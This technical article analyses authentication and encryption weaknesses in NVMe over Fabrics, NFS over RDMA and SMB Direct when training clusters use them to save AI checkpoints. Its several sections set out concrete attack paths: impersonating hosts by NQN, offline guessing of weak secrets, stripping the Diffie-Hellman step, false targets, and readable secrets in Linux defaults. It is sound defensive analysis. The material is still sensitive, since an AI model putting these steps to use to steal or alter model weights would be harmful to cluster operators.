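# Authentication gaps in NVMe over Fabrics, NFS over RDMA and SMB Direct for checkpoint storage

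## How checkpoints travel over RDMA storage, and what needs authenticating

NVMe over Fabrics, NFS over RDMA and SMB Direct are protocols that let a computer use disks in another machine over a network. Each can move data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor in each transfer. Clusters that train large AI models use this kind of storage for checkpoints, among other things. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, usually with the optimizer state needed to resume training.

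Anyone who can read a checkpoint can copy the model, and anyone with write access can change what the next restart loads. The storage system therefore needs to authenticate whoever connects and protect the data after that. RDMA makes both harder because it gains speed by bypassing the software that would normally do the checking.

### What is in a checkpoint, and how big it is

Training runs save checkpoints because machines fail. The accelerators work in lockstep, so one failed node can stop the whole job, which then restarts from its last checkpoint. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 failures in 54 days on about 16,000 accelerators, according to MLCommons, the industry body behind the MLPerf benchmarks. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-GPU cluster that trained a 102-billion-parameter model. The cluster saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours in the main phase of training,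 and the monitoring system counted 523 saves in 55 days.

According to SNIA (2026), a storage industry association, a checkpoint contains model parameters, optimizer state, the state of the random number generators and metadata, with optimizer state often taking up most of the space. These pieces range from tensors to Python dictionaries (*DataStates-LLM*, 2026), so a checkpoint contains program objects as well as numbers.

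Take a model with one trillion parameters. As 16-bit numbers the weights need 2 bytes each, or 2 TB in all. Training commonly keeps a second copy at 32 bits (the master weights, 4 bytes each), because many single updates are too small to register in 16 bits. The widely used Adam optimizer also keeps two running averages for every parameter, its first and second moments, at 4 bytes each. That makes

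2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter, or about 14 TB.

Real checkpoint sizes are close to this figure. Lablup measured 1,295 GB per save, or 12.7 bytes per parameter. Micron, a memory manufacturer, says the checkpoints in the MLPerf Storage benchmark range from 105 GB to 18,000 GB. If the largest is from the benchmark's one-trillion-parameter model, it takes up 18 bytes per parameter.

A thief needs only the 2 TB of weights, not the rest of the checkpoint. A single 200 Gb/s network link carries at most 25 GB per second, so it could transfer the weights in 80 seconds and the full checkpoint in a little over nine minutes.

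### Queue pairs, memory keys and one-sided transfers

On an ordinary TCP connection, the operating system handles each arriving packet and often copies the contents again to move them into the application's buffer. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) argues for RDMA on the grounds that TCP's overhead and processor time become hard to ignore at the data rates of recent GPUs. RDMA allows direct data placement, which puts file or block data into its final memory buffer without an intermediate copy.

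The card that does this is an RNIC. A program drives it through a queue pair, which is a send queue and a receive queue. As *RDMACell* (2026) explains, the program puts a work request on the send queue, bypassing the operating system, and the RNIC carries it out. Each end of a connection has its own queue pair, identified by a 24-bit number.

Most RDMA traffic in training clusters runs over InfiniBand or RoCEv2. InfiniBand is a separate network technology, while RoCEv2 wraps the same RDMA packets in UDP and IP so they can cross Ethernet. iWARP runs RDMA over TCP/IP, but *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes it as less common in large-scale training.

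*NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), a security analysis of RDMA and NVMe over Fabrics, describes how an RNIC checks an incoming packet. The card first verifies two checksums. It then looks up the destination queue pair number and the sender's network address in its table of open connections. Finally, it compares the packet sequence number, a 24-bit counter, with the next expected value. If these match, the card accepts the packet. None of these checks uses a secret. The checksums catch transmission errors, but anyone who can compose a packet can also compute them, which makes forged packets possible.

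After these checks, the two main kinds of transfer work differently. A message (an RDMA send) lands in a buffer that the receiving program has set aside for it. The program gets a notice, reads the message and decides what to do. In a one-sided read or write, the initiator instead specifies an address in the other machine's memory, and the RNIC there fetches or stores the bytes. *Remote Direct Memory Access Transport for Remote Procedure Call Version 1* (Lever, Simpson and Talpey, 2017), the standard for running NFS over RDMA, specifies that no completion notice appears on the remote side. The program that owns the memory never sees the request, so it cannot refuse it.

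The remaining control is the memory key. A program must register a region of memory before other machines can reach it, and registration produces a key (at most 32 bits in the NFS standard) that a remote machine must present with every read or write. The RNIC checks that the key is valid for that connection and that memory, but it cannot check who is presenting it. Taranov and colleagues conclude that application software cannot verify a one-sided request before the RNIC has executed it.

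### One write and one read

Lablup traced a checkpoint save and found that the contents of GPU memory go first to a staging buffer in the node's ordinary memory. The operating system then writes them to the file server as NFS requests of about 1 MB each, so a 1,295 GB save takes well over a million requests. Lablup's storage network is RoCE, which can also carry plain TCP, so the network alone doesn't show whether this NFS traffic used RDMA. For other traffic, some systems avoid a staging copy by using GPUDirect RDMA, which lets compatible cards access GPU memory directly. *The Life of a Token* describes its use between nodes.

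Where NFS does run over RDMA, a large write request goes like this:

1. The GPU node registers the memory that holds the data and obtains a memory key.
2. It sends the server a short message, which names the file and gives the address, length and key of the waiting data.
3. The server's RNIC issues an RDMA read and pulls the data out of the GPU node's memory.
4. The server processes the write and sends a message back, after which the GPU node can withdraw the key.

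A restart reverses the flow. The GPU node registers an empty buffer and sends a request with the buffer's address and key. The server fetches the data from its disks, places it in the buffer with an RDMA write, and then sends a message reporting that the read is complete.

NVMe over Fabrics uses the same pattern but calls the machine that uses the storage the host and the machine that serves it the target. The main exception, according to Taranov and colleagues, is that a small write (usually under 4,096 bytes) travels inside the request message. Checkpoint data mostly moves in far larger pieces.

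In both protocols the server issues the one-sided transfers, so the GPU node has to open its memory to the network. The request also travels separately from the data. When the reply message signals that a read has finished, the GPU node uses whatever bytes the buffer holds. Authenticating the messages would therefore leave the bulk of the checkpoint unauthenticated, unless the messages also carried a check on the data.

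The cluster Lablup measured may have had room for protection that uses some bandwidth, though the measurements don't show how much processor time was available for encryption. Restarts, which loaded the training data as well as the checkpoint, took a median of 31 minutes and on average used 21.5% of the storage system's maximum read bandwidth. Saves used 16.0% of the maximum write bandwidth. Lablup concluded that a faster network alone would probably do little to shorten restarts. VAST Data, which supplied the storage, reports that 40 production runs drained checkpoints to shared storage at 50–200 GB/s. At those rates, the 14 TB example takes between 70 seconds and just under five minutes.

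### Blocks, files, and where each protocol turns up

In NVMe over Fabrics, the target presents a disk as numbered blocks, and the host puts its own file system on top. In NFS (Network File System, long the usual choice on Linux and Unix) and SMB (Server Message Block, the Windows file-sharing protocol), the server manages the file system and clients ask for files by name.

A file server can check whether a particular user may open a particular checkpoint. An NVMe target can't, because it handles only hosts and block numbers and has no files to which user permissions could apply. The host's operating system therefore has to keep users apart, and anyone who bypasses it has access to the disk.

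Of the three protocols, NFS over RDMA is the easiest to link to training clusters. *NetApp AFF A90 Storage Systems with NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD* (Arnette, 2025) describes Ethernet-attached storage for SuperPOD, NVIDIA's blueprint for large GPU clusters, and NetApp's documentation for the design lists NFS over RDMA as one of the ways it achieves the promised performance. Everpure, another storage vendor, offers NFS over RDMA on RoCEv2 for SuperPODs built from the newer GB200 and GB300 systems. These sales and design documents show that vendors offer the combination for current hardware, but not how many clusters run it.

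The evidence for NVMe over Fabrics is broader and less specific. In *sNVMe-oF*, Chrapek, Orenbach and colleagues (2025) call it the standard solution for storage that is separate from the compute servers in modern data centers, and they tested their own secured version on an AI training workload. However, their claim is about data centers in general, and they tested a research prototype, not a production cluster saving a frontier model. The protocol can also be hidden behind a file server that uses it to reach its own drives.

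SMB Direct, which runs SMB over RDMA, appears to be rare in training clusters. Microsoft lists only Windows systems as meeting its requirements and gives Hyper-V and SQL Server as typical workloads, while large training clusters overwhelmingly run Linux. Storage designs for AI do include SMB, but in a secondary role. Everpure lists it next to NFS over RDMA but doesn't say that it uses RDMA, and IBM includes it among the standard protocols for sharing results. That SMB Direct is rare is inferred from documents like these, since nobody seems to have published a count. It is still a useful comparison because Microsoft has changed it so that encryption no longer disables direct data placement.

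Many large systems save checkpoints over something other than NVMe over Fabrics, NFS over RDMA or SMB Direct. Argonne National Laboratory's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reports results for a supercomputer with more than 60,000 GPUs, whose file systems are DAOS and Lustre.

### Four questions about every transfer

People often ask whether a storage protocol "has authentication", and the question is too coarse to be much use. It runs together four things that a protocol can provide or omit separately:

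1. Which machine is connecting?
2. Which user is asking?
3. Has anyone altered the data?
4. Can anyone else read it?

NVMe over Fabrics has a login protocol in which a host proves its identity when it connects, but that proof doesn't cover the packets that follow. An NFS request normally includes the user's identity without proof of it. A keyed checksum on each message, which SMB calls signing, reveals alteration but leaves the content readable. Encryption hides the content, but some forms of it don't reveal alteration.

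The question about alteration involves two properties that Chrapek and colleagues distinguish. Integrity means that nobody has modified the data, and freshness means that the data is not out of date. If an attacker swaps today's checkpoint for last week's, every byte is genuine and any checksum stored alongside it still matches, but the training run resumes from the wrong place. Chrapek and colleagues also stress that protecting data on the network does not protect data at rest on the disks, so the stored file needs other defenses even if all four questions are fully answered for data in transit.

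### Four places to attack from

How much each question matters depends on where the attacker stands. Four positions cover most of the published work.

A *reachable host* is an attacker who can send ordinary traffic to the storage server but has no administrator rights. This is the weakest position and probably the easiest to obtain. The attacker can try to connect and claim a name, and whether that works depends on how strictly the server checks machine and user identity.

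A *same-node user* has an ordinary account on a machine whose RNIC also carries a storage connection. Taranov and colleagues use this as one of their two threat models. They assume that the card isn't virtualized to separate users, and they call the model prevalent in private clusters that use RDMA and NVMe over Fabrics. How much it applies to training depends on how jobs are scheduled. On Lablup's cluster, jobs spanning 60 of the 63 nodes ran for about 97% of the observed time, which would leave few other users on the nodes that wrote checkpoints. A cluster that packs several small jobs onto each node is more exposed.

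A *hostile host* is an attacker with administrator rights on another machine on the storage network, who can therefore build arbitrary packets and take over another machine's network address. This is the second attacker model in Taranov and colleagues. In both models, they assume that the attacker cannot eavesdrop and that the target already rejects unauthorized connections, so their results concern attacks that login checks do not prevent.

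An *on-path attacker* can read or alter the traffic between a host and its storage, for example from a switch. Chrapek and colleagues assume an adversary at least this strong, who may be a data center administrator and can observe, replay or tamper with requests and responses. They also do not trust the storage devices.

Many training clusters put storage on a separate network. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes two 400 Gb/s Ethernet links per node to dedicated storage switches. The cluster in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) has one 200 Gb/s card per node for loading data and checkpoints, and NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* specifies 400 Gb/s InfiniBand as the storage fabric. Lablup and *SAKURAONE* say the separation is meant to stop checkpoint traffic from slowing the traffic between GPUs. It also keeps machines elsewhere in the building away from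 the storage servers, but every GPU node still needs a card on the storage network to save its share of the checkpoint. An attacker who gains administrator rights on any GPU node is therefore a hostile host to all the others.

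## How NVMe over Fabrics authenticates a host

In its simplest configuration, an NVMe target identifies a host only by its NVMe Qualified Name (NQN), a line of text that often ends in a long identifier. The target groups its storage into subsystems, each with its own NQN, and keeps a list of the hosts that may connect to each subsystem. A connecting host sends its NQN, and the target checks it against the list. Linux targets also have a setting that admits any host, which Oracle turns off in its guide to NVMe authentication.

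### Stating another host's name

An allow list filters hosts by name but does not verify who is using each name. In *Securing an NVMe-oF IP Fabric*, DeSanti (2021) treats uncontrolled access and impersonation as separate threats and says access control does not prevent impersonation.

An attacker who knows the NQN of a GPU node that saves checkpoints can connect to the target from another host that can reach it and present that NQN. The target then gives the attacker the same access as the real node. The attacker can read the disk block by block and reassemble the checkpoint, or write to blocks while the real node's file system is using them. File permissions don't prevent this, because only the real node enforces them.

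NQNs make poor secrets. A host sends its NQN unencrypted each time it connects, unless an encrypted channel is already in place, and Linux hosts keep the NQN in a file. Some NQNs are also easy to guess. *Navigating NVMe-oF Authentication* (Chawdhary and Dani, 2025), a talk about a lab deployment, shows three that consist mostly of zeros before the final 12 digits and differ only in their last character. A random NQN would be far harder to guess, but anyone who has seen it once could still reuse it.

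### The login, step by step

In-band authentication requires the host to prove that it holds a key without sending the key over the network. The protocol, DH-HMAC-CHAP, is a stronger version of the challenge-and-response login in iSCSI, an older network storage protocol. One side sends a random challenge, and the other returns a value that it could compute only with the key.

NVM Express, the industry body that publishes the standard, included the protocol in version 2.0 of its base specification. DeSanti (2022), in *Scaling NVMe over IP Fabric Security*, sets out the messages, which with the details of Connect from Oracle go as follows:

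1. The host opens a connection and sends a Connect command, which contains its own NQN and that of the subsystem it wants.
2. The target replies. If it requires a login, the reply has a nonzero value in its authentication-required field, and the host must then start the login.
3. The host sends a negotiation message that lists the hash functions and Diffie-Hellman groups it supports.
4. The target picks one of each and sends a random challenge.
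5. The host computes a response from the challenge and its key, and sends it. It can add a challenge of its own.
6. The target computes the response it expects and compares the two. If they match, it reports success. If the host sent a challenge, the target includes its own response to that.
7. The host checks the target's response and confirms.

These messages travel inside two NVMe commands, Authentication Send and Authentication Receive, on the queue that the Connect command has just set up. Reinecke's *nvme*, the patch that added the login to the Linux host driver, includes a routine that re-authenticates the administrative queue first and then each data queue in turn.

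### The response formula

The host's response in step 5 is

R1 = HMAC(Kh, Ca1 || S1 || T_ID || SC_C || "HostHost" || NQNh || 00h || NQNc)

where || joins values end to end, and the terms are:

- HMAC is a keyed hash. It turns a key and a message into a short value that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. The login can use SHA-256, SHA-384 or SHA-512 as the underlying hash function.
- Kh is the host's key.
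- Ca1 is the challenge. Without Diffie-Hellman it equals C1, the random value that the target sent, which is as long as the output of the hash (32, 48 or 64 bytes).
- S1 is a 32-bit sequence number that accompanies the challenge.
- T_ID is a 16-bit number for this login.
- SC_C is one byte that indicates whether the two sides will go on to set up a TLS channel.
- "HostHost" is fixed text that marks the value as a host's response.
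- NQNh and NQNc are the names of the host and the subsystem, and 00h is a zero byte between them.

Because each challenge is fresh, a recorded response can't be reused for a later login. The two names restrict the response to one host and one subsystem. A rogue target therefore can't relay another target's challenge to a host under its own name and forward the response, because that response would include the rogue's NQN.

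Administrators don't install Kh directly. They install a secret, from which the software computes

Kh = HMAC(secret, NQNh || "NVMe-over-Fabrics").

Two hosts with the same secret then have different keys. This helps if a key leaks, but anyone who has the secret can compute the key for any NQN. The step is also optional. Each secret comes with a two-digit value that specifies the hash function, and in Reinecke's code, 00 means the secret serves as the key unchanged.

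The specification has changed since DeSanti's talk. A Linux patch from March 2026, *[PATCH v2] nvme-auth*, quotes the same Diffie-Hellman formula under later section numbers. The talk and the patch both predate version 2.4, which was released on August 4, 2026, according to AMP's *NVMe 2.4 Released*.

### What Diffie-Hellman adds

The target can choose a "null" group, which omits the Diffie-Hellman exchange. An eavesdropper on such a login sees the response and every term of the formula except Kh. They can then test guesses offline by computing the response for each candidate secret and comparing it with the real one. These guesses never reach the target, so it can't limit them.

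Whether this works depends on how random the secret is. A secret with 40 bits of randomness has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and an attacker who tests a billion per second would try them all in about 18 minutes. A random 32-byte secret has 2^256 possible values, far too many to search.

Diffie-Hellman protects the weak secret from a listener. The two sides agree on a large prime p and a number g, both public. The target picks a random x and sends g^x mod p with its challenge. The host picks a random y and sends g^y mod p with its response. Each side can now compute g^xy mod p, but someone who has seen only the two transmitted values can't feasibly do so. The two sides hash this shared number to get a session key KS and use it to disguise the challenge:

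KS = H(g^xy mod p)

Ca1 = HMAC(KS, C1)

The listener still sees C1 but doesn't have Ca1, and without it can't check a guess.

An attacker who poses as the target can still test guesses offline, because they pick x and can therefore compute KS, and the host sends them R1. Asking the target to authenticate as well doesn't prevent this, because the host sends its response first.

An on-path attacker may also be able to remove the Diffie-Hellman step. DeSanti's formula only partly supports Chawdhary and Dani's claim that tampering with the negotiation breaks verification. The formula covers SC_C, so a change to that value would be detected, but it doesn't cover the lists of hash functions and groups. If an attacker deleted every group except null from the host's message, both sides would still compute matching responses. A target can prevent this by refusing the null group.

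This matters mainly for weak secrets, which should be avoidable. According to Oracle, the standard Linux tool generates a random secret of 32, 48 or 64 bytes unless the administrator supplies one. The exchange also helps secure later traffic, because KS goes into the key for a TLS channel if the two sides set one up after the login. Techstrong IT's *NVM Express Updates NVMe Standards for AI Virtualization and Security* reports that the latest specifications prepare for post-quantum security requirements. Diffie-Hellman is the part of this login that a large quantum computer would threaten most.

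### A false target

If the host sends no challenge, the target verifies the host's identity, but the host doesn't verify the target's. An attacker who takes over the target's network address can then send a challenge, ignore the response and report success. The GPU node saves its checkpoint to the attacker's machine, and if it restarts from that checkpoint, it loads whatever data the attacker supplies.

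The reverse challenge is meant to catch this. In step 6, the target has to return

R2 = HMAC(Kc, Ca2 || S2 || T_ID || SC_C || "Controller" || NQNc || 00h || NQNh)

where Kc is the target's key, and Ca2 and S2 come from the host's challenge. The different label and the reversed names keep an attacker from sending the host's own response back to it.

A host can send the second challenge without authenticating the target. Under version 2.2 of the specification, as quoted in a comment in the Linux target's code (*fabrics cmd auth*), a sequence number of zero indicates this. The host still has a reason to send the challenge, because the TLS key depends on both challenges.

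According to Oracle, the Linux host driver starts the login when the target's reply to Connect requests it. A false target could leave out that request. Unless the host refuses connections without a login, it would then never send its reverse challenge, and the target's key would make no difference. Oracle's guide doesn't describe a setting for refusing such connections, so an operator who depends on two-way authentication should test what the host does when the target doesn't request a login.

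Two-way authentication also doesn't stop an on-path attacker who forwards every login message unchanged between the host and the target. Both responses are genuine, so authentication succeeds, and the attacker is still on the path when data transfer begins.

### How many keys a cluster needs

DH-HMAC-CHAP uses symmetric keys, so the machine that checks a response needs the same key as the machine that produced it. Any target that can verify a host can therefore impersonate that host.

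The easiest arrangement is to give each host one key and install a copy on every subsystem. Chawdhary and Dani show that an attacker who compromises one subsystem gets the keys of all the hosts and can log in to every other subsystem as any of them. One badly maintained storage server therefore exposes the checkpoints on all the others.

Two-way authentication creates the same problem in the other direction, because each host needs the subsystems' keys to check their responses. If each subsystem uses the same key with every host, an attacker who gains administrator rights on one GPU node can pose as any of those subsystems to any other node. This is a serious weakness in a training cluster, which has far more GPU nodes than storage servers and runs users' code on the GPU nodes.

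The alternative is a separate key for each pair of host and subsystem. A compromised subsystem then reveals only keys that work on that subsystem. The price is N x M keys for N subsystems and M hosts. A cluster with 16,000 accelerators, about the size of the one that trained Llama 3, has 2,000 hosts at eight accelerators each. If it has 50 subsystems and every host uses all of them, that makes

50 x 2,000 = 100,000 keys,

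or twice as many if the targets also use a separate key for each pair.

Keeping the keys up to date is a burden even with one key per machine. DeSanti's example has 100 hosts and 25 subsystems, with authentication in both directions. Adding one host means updating all 25 subsystems, and adding one subsystem means updating all 100 hosts. DeSanti concludes that DH-HMAC-CHAP in this plain form is difficult to deploy.

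### Two experiments with shared and separate keys

Chawdhary and Dani tested both arrangements in their lab, over TCP. In the first experiment, one host logged in to a subsystem with its key, and a second host then logged in with the same key. Their slides list failure as the expected result for the second host and present its success as a vulnerability of the single-key model.

The result is less surprising than that suggests, because the target checks whether the connecting machine knows the key on file for the NQN it states. The slides don't show whose NQN the second host stated. If it stated the first host's, it was impersonating that host with a copied key, which a challenge-and-response login can't detect. If it stated its own, the target must have had the same key on file for both hosts. The secret in the test had the code 00, so the software didn't tie it to an NQN, but a different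 code wouldn't have kept out a machine that had the secret itself. The experiment confirms that the login proves only that the machine has a key. DeSanti already said in a 2021 talk that each NQN needs a different key.

The second finding, which is more useful to an operator, concerns automatic discovery, in which a host queries the network for available subsystems. With a single key, both automatic discovery and manual setup worked consistently. When Chawdhary and Dani gave the target multiple keys, automatic discovery failed to find more than one subsystem. They don't identify the cause, and other software may behave differently. Although multiple keys are safer, an administrator who hit this failure with thousands of hosts to connect would be tempted to go back to single keys.

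### The Authentication Verification Entity

NVM Express responded to the key problem with the Authentication Verification Entity (AVE), a central server that checks responses on behalf of hosts and targets. DeSanti described it in 2022 as work in progress. *What's New* (Allison, 2023) lists it among the proposals that NVM Express had ratified over the previous year. In August 2024, NVM Express announced it among the new capabilities accompanying version 2.1 of the base specification.

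With an AVE, the target still sends the challenge and receives the response. It then passes the response to the AVE along with the two NQNs, the challenge and the other terms of the formula. The AVE looks up the host's key, computes the expected response and reports to the target whether the two responses match. The target never has the host's key. In DeSanti's 2022 procedure, the administrator adds each key to the AVE's database and installs it on the machine it belongs to.

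This makes a single key per host safe against a compromised target. For the cluster with 2,000 hosts and 50 subsystems, the three arrangements compare as follows, counting only the keys that hosts use to authenticate:

| | One key per host | One key per pair | One key per host, with an AVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host keys to create | 2,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Work to add one host | Copy one key to 50 subsystems | Create 50 keys and install one on each subsystem | Add one record to the AVE |
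| What a compromised subsystem reveals | Keys that work on every subsystem | Keys that work on that subsystem only | No host keys |

Two-way authentication adds one key per subsystem, for a total of 2,050. Each machine also needs a key for its TLS connection to the AVE. Hosts and targets can adopt the AVE independently, so an operator can start with the storage servers and leave the GPU nodes as they are.

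Central verification has precedents. *NVMe over Fabrics Security Update* (DeSanti, 2023) notes that iSCSI and Fibre Channel could both delegate the check to a RADIUS server, a general-purpose login service, but describes that option as obsolete.

The AVE has every key, so an attacker who breaks into it can impersonate any host to any target and any target to any host. Logins also depend on the AVE being available. If the whole example cluster reconnected after a power failure, with every host using every subsystem, the AVE would have to check at least 100,000 responses before all the GPU nodes could reach their checkpoints. DeSanti's talks describe the design but include no measurements of this load.

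Software support seems to be at an early stage. libnvme's *nvme_get_log_ave_discover* (2025) documents a Linux library function that retrieves information about available AVEs, not one that uses an AVE during a login. Chawdhary and Dani recommend that sites with single keys migrate to an AVE, but in September 2025 they were only considering evaluating it. Their conclusion that the AVE is secure and has no scaling problem is therefore based on its design, not on testing.

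### Whether the login works over RDMA

Sources disagree on whether in-band authentication is available for RDMA. *NeVerMore*, by Taranov and colleagues, says it works only over TCP. Chawdhary and Dani name both TCP and RDMA as fabrics for NVMe over Fabrics and describe the login as part of the NVMe connection setup.

The specification's structure favors the broader view that DH-HMAC-CHAP is not limited to TCP. According to DeSanti, DH-HMAC-CHAP is in the base specification, which applies to every transport, while TLS is in the TCP transport specification. The login messages are also ordinary NVMe commands, which an RDMA connection can carry.

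The Linux code supports the same conclusion, and its history may explain the disagreement. The draft that Müller (2021) reviewed in *[PATCH 06/11] nvme* depended on the TCP driver, and its help text limited the feature to the TCP transport. The version that Reinecke got into the kernel depends only on the core NVMe driver, and its help text mentions NVMe over Fabrics without naming a transport. Anyone who read the draft in 2021 had good reason to call the feature TCP-only. The claim in *NeVerMore* may come from that draft, but this is a guess.

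SPDK (Storage Performance Development Kit) is a widely used set of storage software that runs outside the operating system's kernel. Sztyber writes in *doc*, an addition to its documentation, that SPDK's host driver and target both support the login, and mentions no restriction on the transport. The neighboring section on TLS, by contrast, is explicitly about TCP connections.

The specification and the merged Linux code therefore do not limit the login to TCP. There is much less evidence that people use it over RDMA. Oracle, Sztyber, and Chawdhary and Dani all use TCP in their examples, and Red Hat announces full support for the feature under the heading of NVMe over TCP. An operator with an RDMA storage network should check that its host and target complete a login over RDMA before relying on it.

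### Defaults in Linux and SPDK

By default, neither the Linux target nor the SPDK target requires a host to authenticate. Both require it only if the administrator has configured a key for that host, and otherwise rely on the allow list. Oracle demonstrates that once a key is configured, a Linux target refuses a host that connects with no key or the wrong one.

The feature may also be missing from a Linux kernel. Reinecke made it a build option, with the advice "If unsure, say N". Oracle includes it in the kernel it ships with Oracle Linux 9, but says people who build the standard kernel have to turn it on. The host and the target have separate options.

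By default, the Linux target uses SHA-256 and the null group, which omits the Diffie-Hellman exchange. The SPDK target picks the strongest hash function and group that both sides support, and administrators can limit the choice further. A weak secret is therefore more exposed on a Linux target with default settings than on an SPDK target.

Two-way authentication is optional in both Linux and SPDK. A Linux host sends a reverse challenge only if it has the target's key, and SPDK also needs a second key for this. If an administrator follows only the required steps in either set of instructions, the target can identify its hosts but not the other way around.

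Reinecke's code lets an administrator replace the key on a live connection and run the login again. If the new login fails, the host driver doesn't close the connection, and according to a comment in the code, the old credentials remain valid until the target closes the connection. Changing a key therefore doesn't necessarily cut off a host that is already connected.

The same code puts the host's secret in a status file that every account on the machine can read. A user who reads the secret can log in to the storage as the host, so it is worth checking whether later kernels have changed this.

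## What protects NVMe data after login

After the target reports that the DH-HMAC-CHAP login succeeded, it accepts commands because they arrive on the connection that passed the login. Nothing in the commands or data proves that the host sent them, so an attacker who can insert packets into the connection doesn't need the host's key. Repeating the login on a live connection shows only that the real host is still there.

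According to DeSanti, authentication protects against impersonation, and a secure channel protects against eavesdropping and alteration. A secure channel encrypts all traffic and adds a keyed integrity check. The NVMe over TCP specification includes a secure channel, while NVMe over RDMA depends on what the underlying network can provide.

### TLS on NVMe over TCP

Revision 1.1 of the NVM Express TCP transport specification (2024) makes TLS optional. A host that uses TLS opens a TCP connection, completes a TLS 1.3 handshake and only then sends its first NVMe message. TLS encrypts the Connect command, all later commands and the checkpoint data.

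NVMe over TCP also has optional "digests" on headers and data, which an administrator could mistake for protection. Like the checksums on RDMA packets, they use no secret, so an attacker who alters a message can recompute them.

NVMe uses TLS with pre-shared keys (PSKs), so both machines must have the same secret before they connect. NVM Express decided to put off using certificates, which web servers use to prove their identity to TLS clients. DeSanti explains that, unlike web certificates, NVMe certificates would need a special format to identify machines by NQN and would have to be issued and revoked by hardware vendors.

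An administrator installs a configured key of 32 or 48 bytes on both machines. The software can store it unchanged or first tie it to one host:

PRK = HKDF-Extract(0, configured key)

retained key = HKDF-Expand-Label(PRK, "HostNQN", NQNh, length of configured key)

HKDF is a standard way to derive one key from another. Once the software has stored the retained key, it must destroy the configured key. A further HKDF step produces the key that TLS uses.

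In its first TLS message, the host sends an identifier for the pre-shared key (PSK) it proposes to use. The identifier contains the NQNs of both machines and a keyed hash made with the PSK. This message is unencrypted, so an eavesdropper can read the NQNs, but they are of little use without the key. The target compares the NQNs in the identifier with those in the Connect command and refuses the connection if they differ, so a host with its own valid key can't connect under another host's NQN.

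Implementations must also support a fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange for each TLS connection. With that exchange, an attacker who records a checkpoint transfer and later steals the PSK can't decrypt the recording. Some implementations also offer a mode that omits the exchange. Administrators should turn that mode off, and the specification requires implementations to let them do so.

### Getting the TLS key from the login

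Using a separate PSK for each pair of machines creates the same key-management problem as login. The example cluster of 2,000 hosts would need 100,000 PSKs. DeSanti warns that if a site uses one PSK everywhere, compromising a single node could expose every channel.

The login can generate the PSK instead:

generated key = HMAC(KS, C1 || C2)

KS is the session key from the Diffie-Hellman exchange, and C1 and C2 are the two challenges. Administrators then need to manage only the login secrets. In the example, there are 2,050 of these if an Authentication Verification Entity checks the responses.

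The procedure uses two connections for the administrative queue:

1. The host opens a TCP connection without TLS and sends a Connect command.
2. It logs in, and both sides compute the generated key.
3. They close the connection.
4. The host opens a new connection, completes a TLS handshake with the generated key and sends Connect again.
5. It opens a separate TLS connection for each data queue, using the same key.

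Originally, the two sides switched to TLS on the connection they had used for the login. DeSanti recounts that an early implementer asked what to do with NVMe commands that arrived during the TLS handshake. The designers hadn't expected any, and commands accepted then would have bypassed TLS. NVM Express (2024) says in its list of changes that the new procedure prevents common flaws of this kind. The procedure closes the login connection, which discards any stray commands, and runs the handshake on a second connection, which closes if unexpected traffic arrives during the handshake.

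Generating a TLS key also fixes two weaknesses that the login has when used alone. An attacker who forwards the login messages unchanged can't compute KS, so they can't read anything sent after the login. An attacker also can't remove the Diffie-Hellman step unnoticed, because requesting a TLS key with the null group now produces an error. The Linux target uses the null group by default, so an administrator would probably have to change that setting before generating a TLS key.

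A one-way login leaves a gap because the formula for the generated key contains neither machine's long-term key. If the host doesn't verify the target, a false target can run its own Diffie-Hellman exchange with the host, compute KS and derive the same generated key. The TLS handshake would succeed, and the GPU node would send its checkpoint to the attacker over an encrypted connection. Two-way authentication prevents this, as does a configured PSK, which the false target wouldn't have.

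NVM Express recommends replacing generated keys periodically, for example every hour. Replacing a key, like replacing the login secret, doesn't close connections that are already open.

Revision 1.1 doesn't cover attacks by quantum computers. A large quantum computer could break both Diffie-Hellman exchanges in a recorded session and recover a generated PSK, but it couldn't recover a random configured PSK that way. So until products include the quantum-resistant algorithms that Techstrong IT reports in the 2026 specifications, a configured PSK has an advantage for weights that must stay secret for many years.

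### Requiring TLS at both ends

TLS can be disabled, permitted or required on each machine. According to DeSanti, a host set to "permitted" tries TLS if the target advertises it. If the handshake fails, the host may connect without TLS, unless the target's discovery record marks TLS as required. This makes "permitted" risky on a network where an attacker may be on the path, because they could make the handshake fail by dropping packets.

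A target that requires TLS closes the connection if the host doesn't start a handshake. This keeps out unencrypted hosts but doesn't protect a host that connects to a false target, since the attacker's machine can accept unencrypted connections. The GPU nodes therefore also need the "required" setting.

### Why TLS doesn't fit one-sided transfers

TLS divides a connection's byte stream into records of up to 16 KB. The sender encrypts each record and attaches an authentication tag. The receiver needs the complete record, in the right order, before it can check the tag and pass on the data. A 14 TB checkpoint would take about 850 million full-size records.

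During a one-sided write over RoCEv2 or InfiniBand, an RNIC places the data from each packet (at most 4 KB) straight into the final buffer, with no such stream to work from. The packet headers specify where the data belongs, so the card must be able to read them.

Software could encrypt the data before the transfer and decrypt it afterward, but the processors at both ends would then have to handle every byte, which RDMA is meant to avoid. The headers would also remain unencrypted, including the queue pair number and, in a one-sided request, the memory key.

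The remaining option is for the RNIC to run TLS itself. DeSanti said in 2023 that RNICs did not implement TLS in their RDMA hardware, and that no specification defined TLS for NVMe over RDMA. That applies even to iWARP, which runs over TCP.

### What the RDMA specification covers

NVM Express's RDMA transport specification, revision 1.0c (2023), doesn't mention TLS, IPsec or any other secure channel. Its discovery record lacks an equivalent of the field that shows whether a TCP target supports TLS. The RDMA record gives the queue pair type, the network type and the connection method. On InfiniBand it can also include a partition key, a number that limits which machines can communicate with each other. Every packet carries this key unencrypted, so it separates groups of machines but doesn't prove who sent a packet.

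The specification's "Key Management" section is about memory keys. The host is responsible for invalidating each key when the command that used it finishes. It can ask the target to do this remotely, but it must check that this happened, because the target may ignore the request. These rules shorten the time in which a stolen key would work, but they don't hide the key from someone who can read the command.

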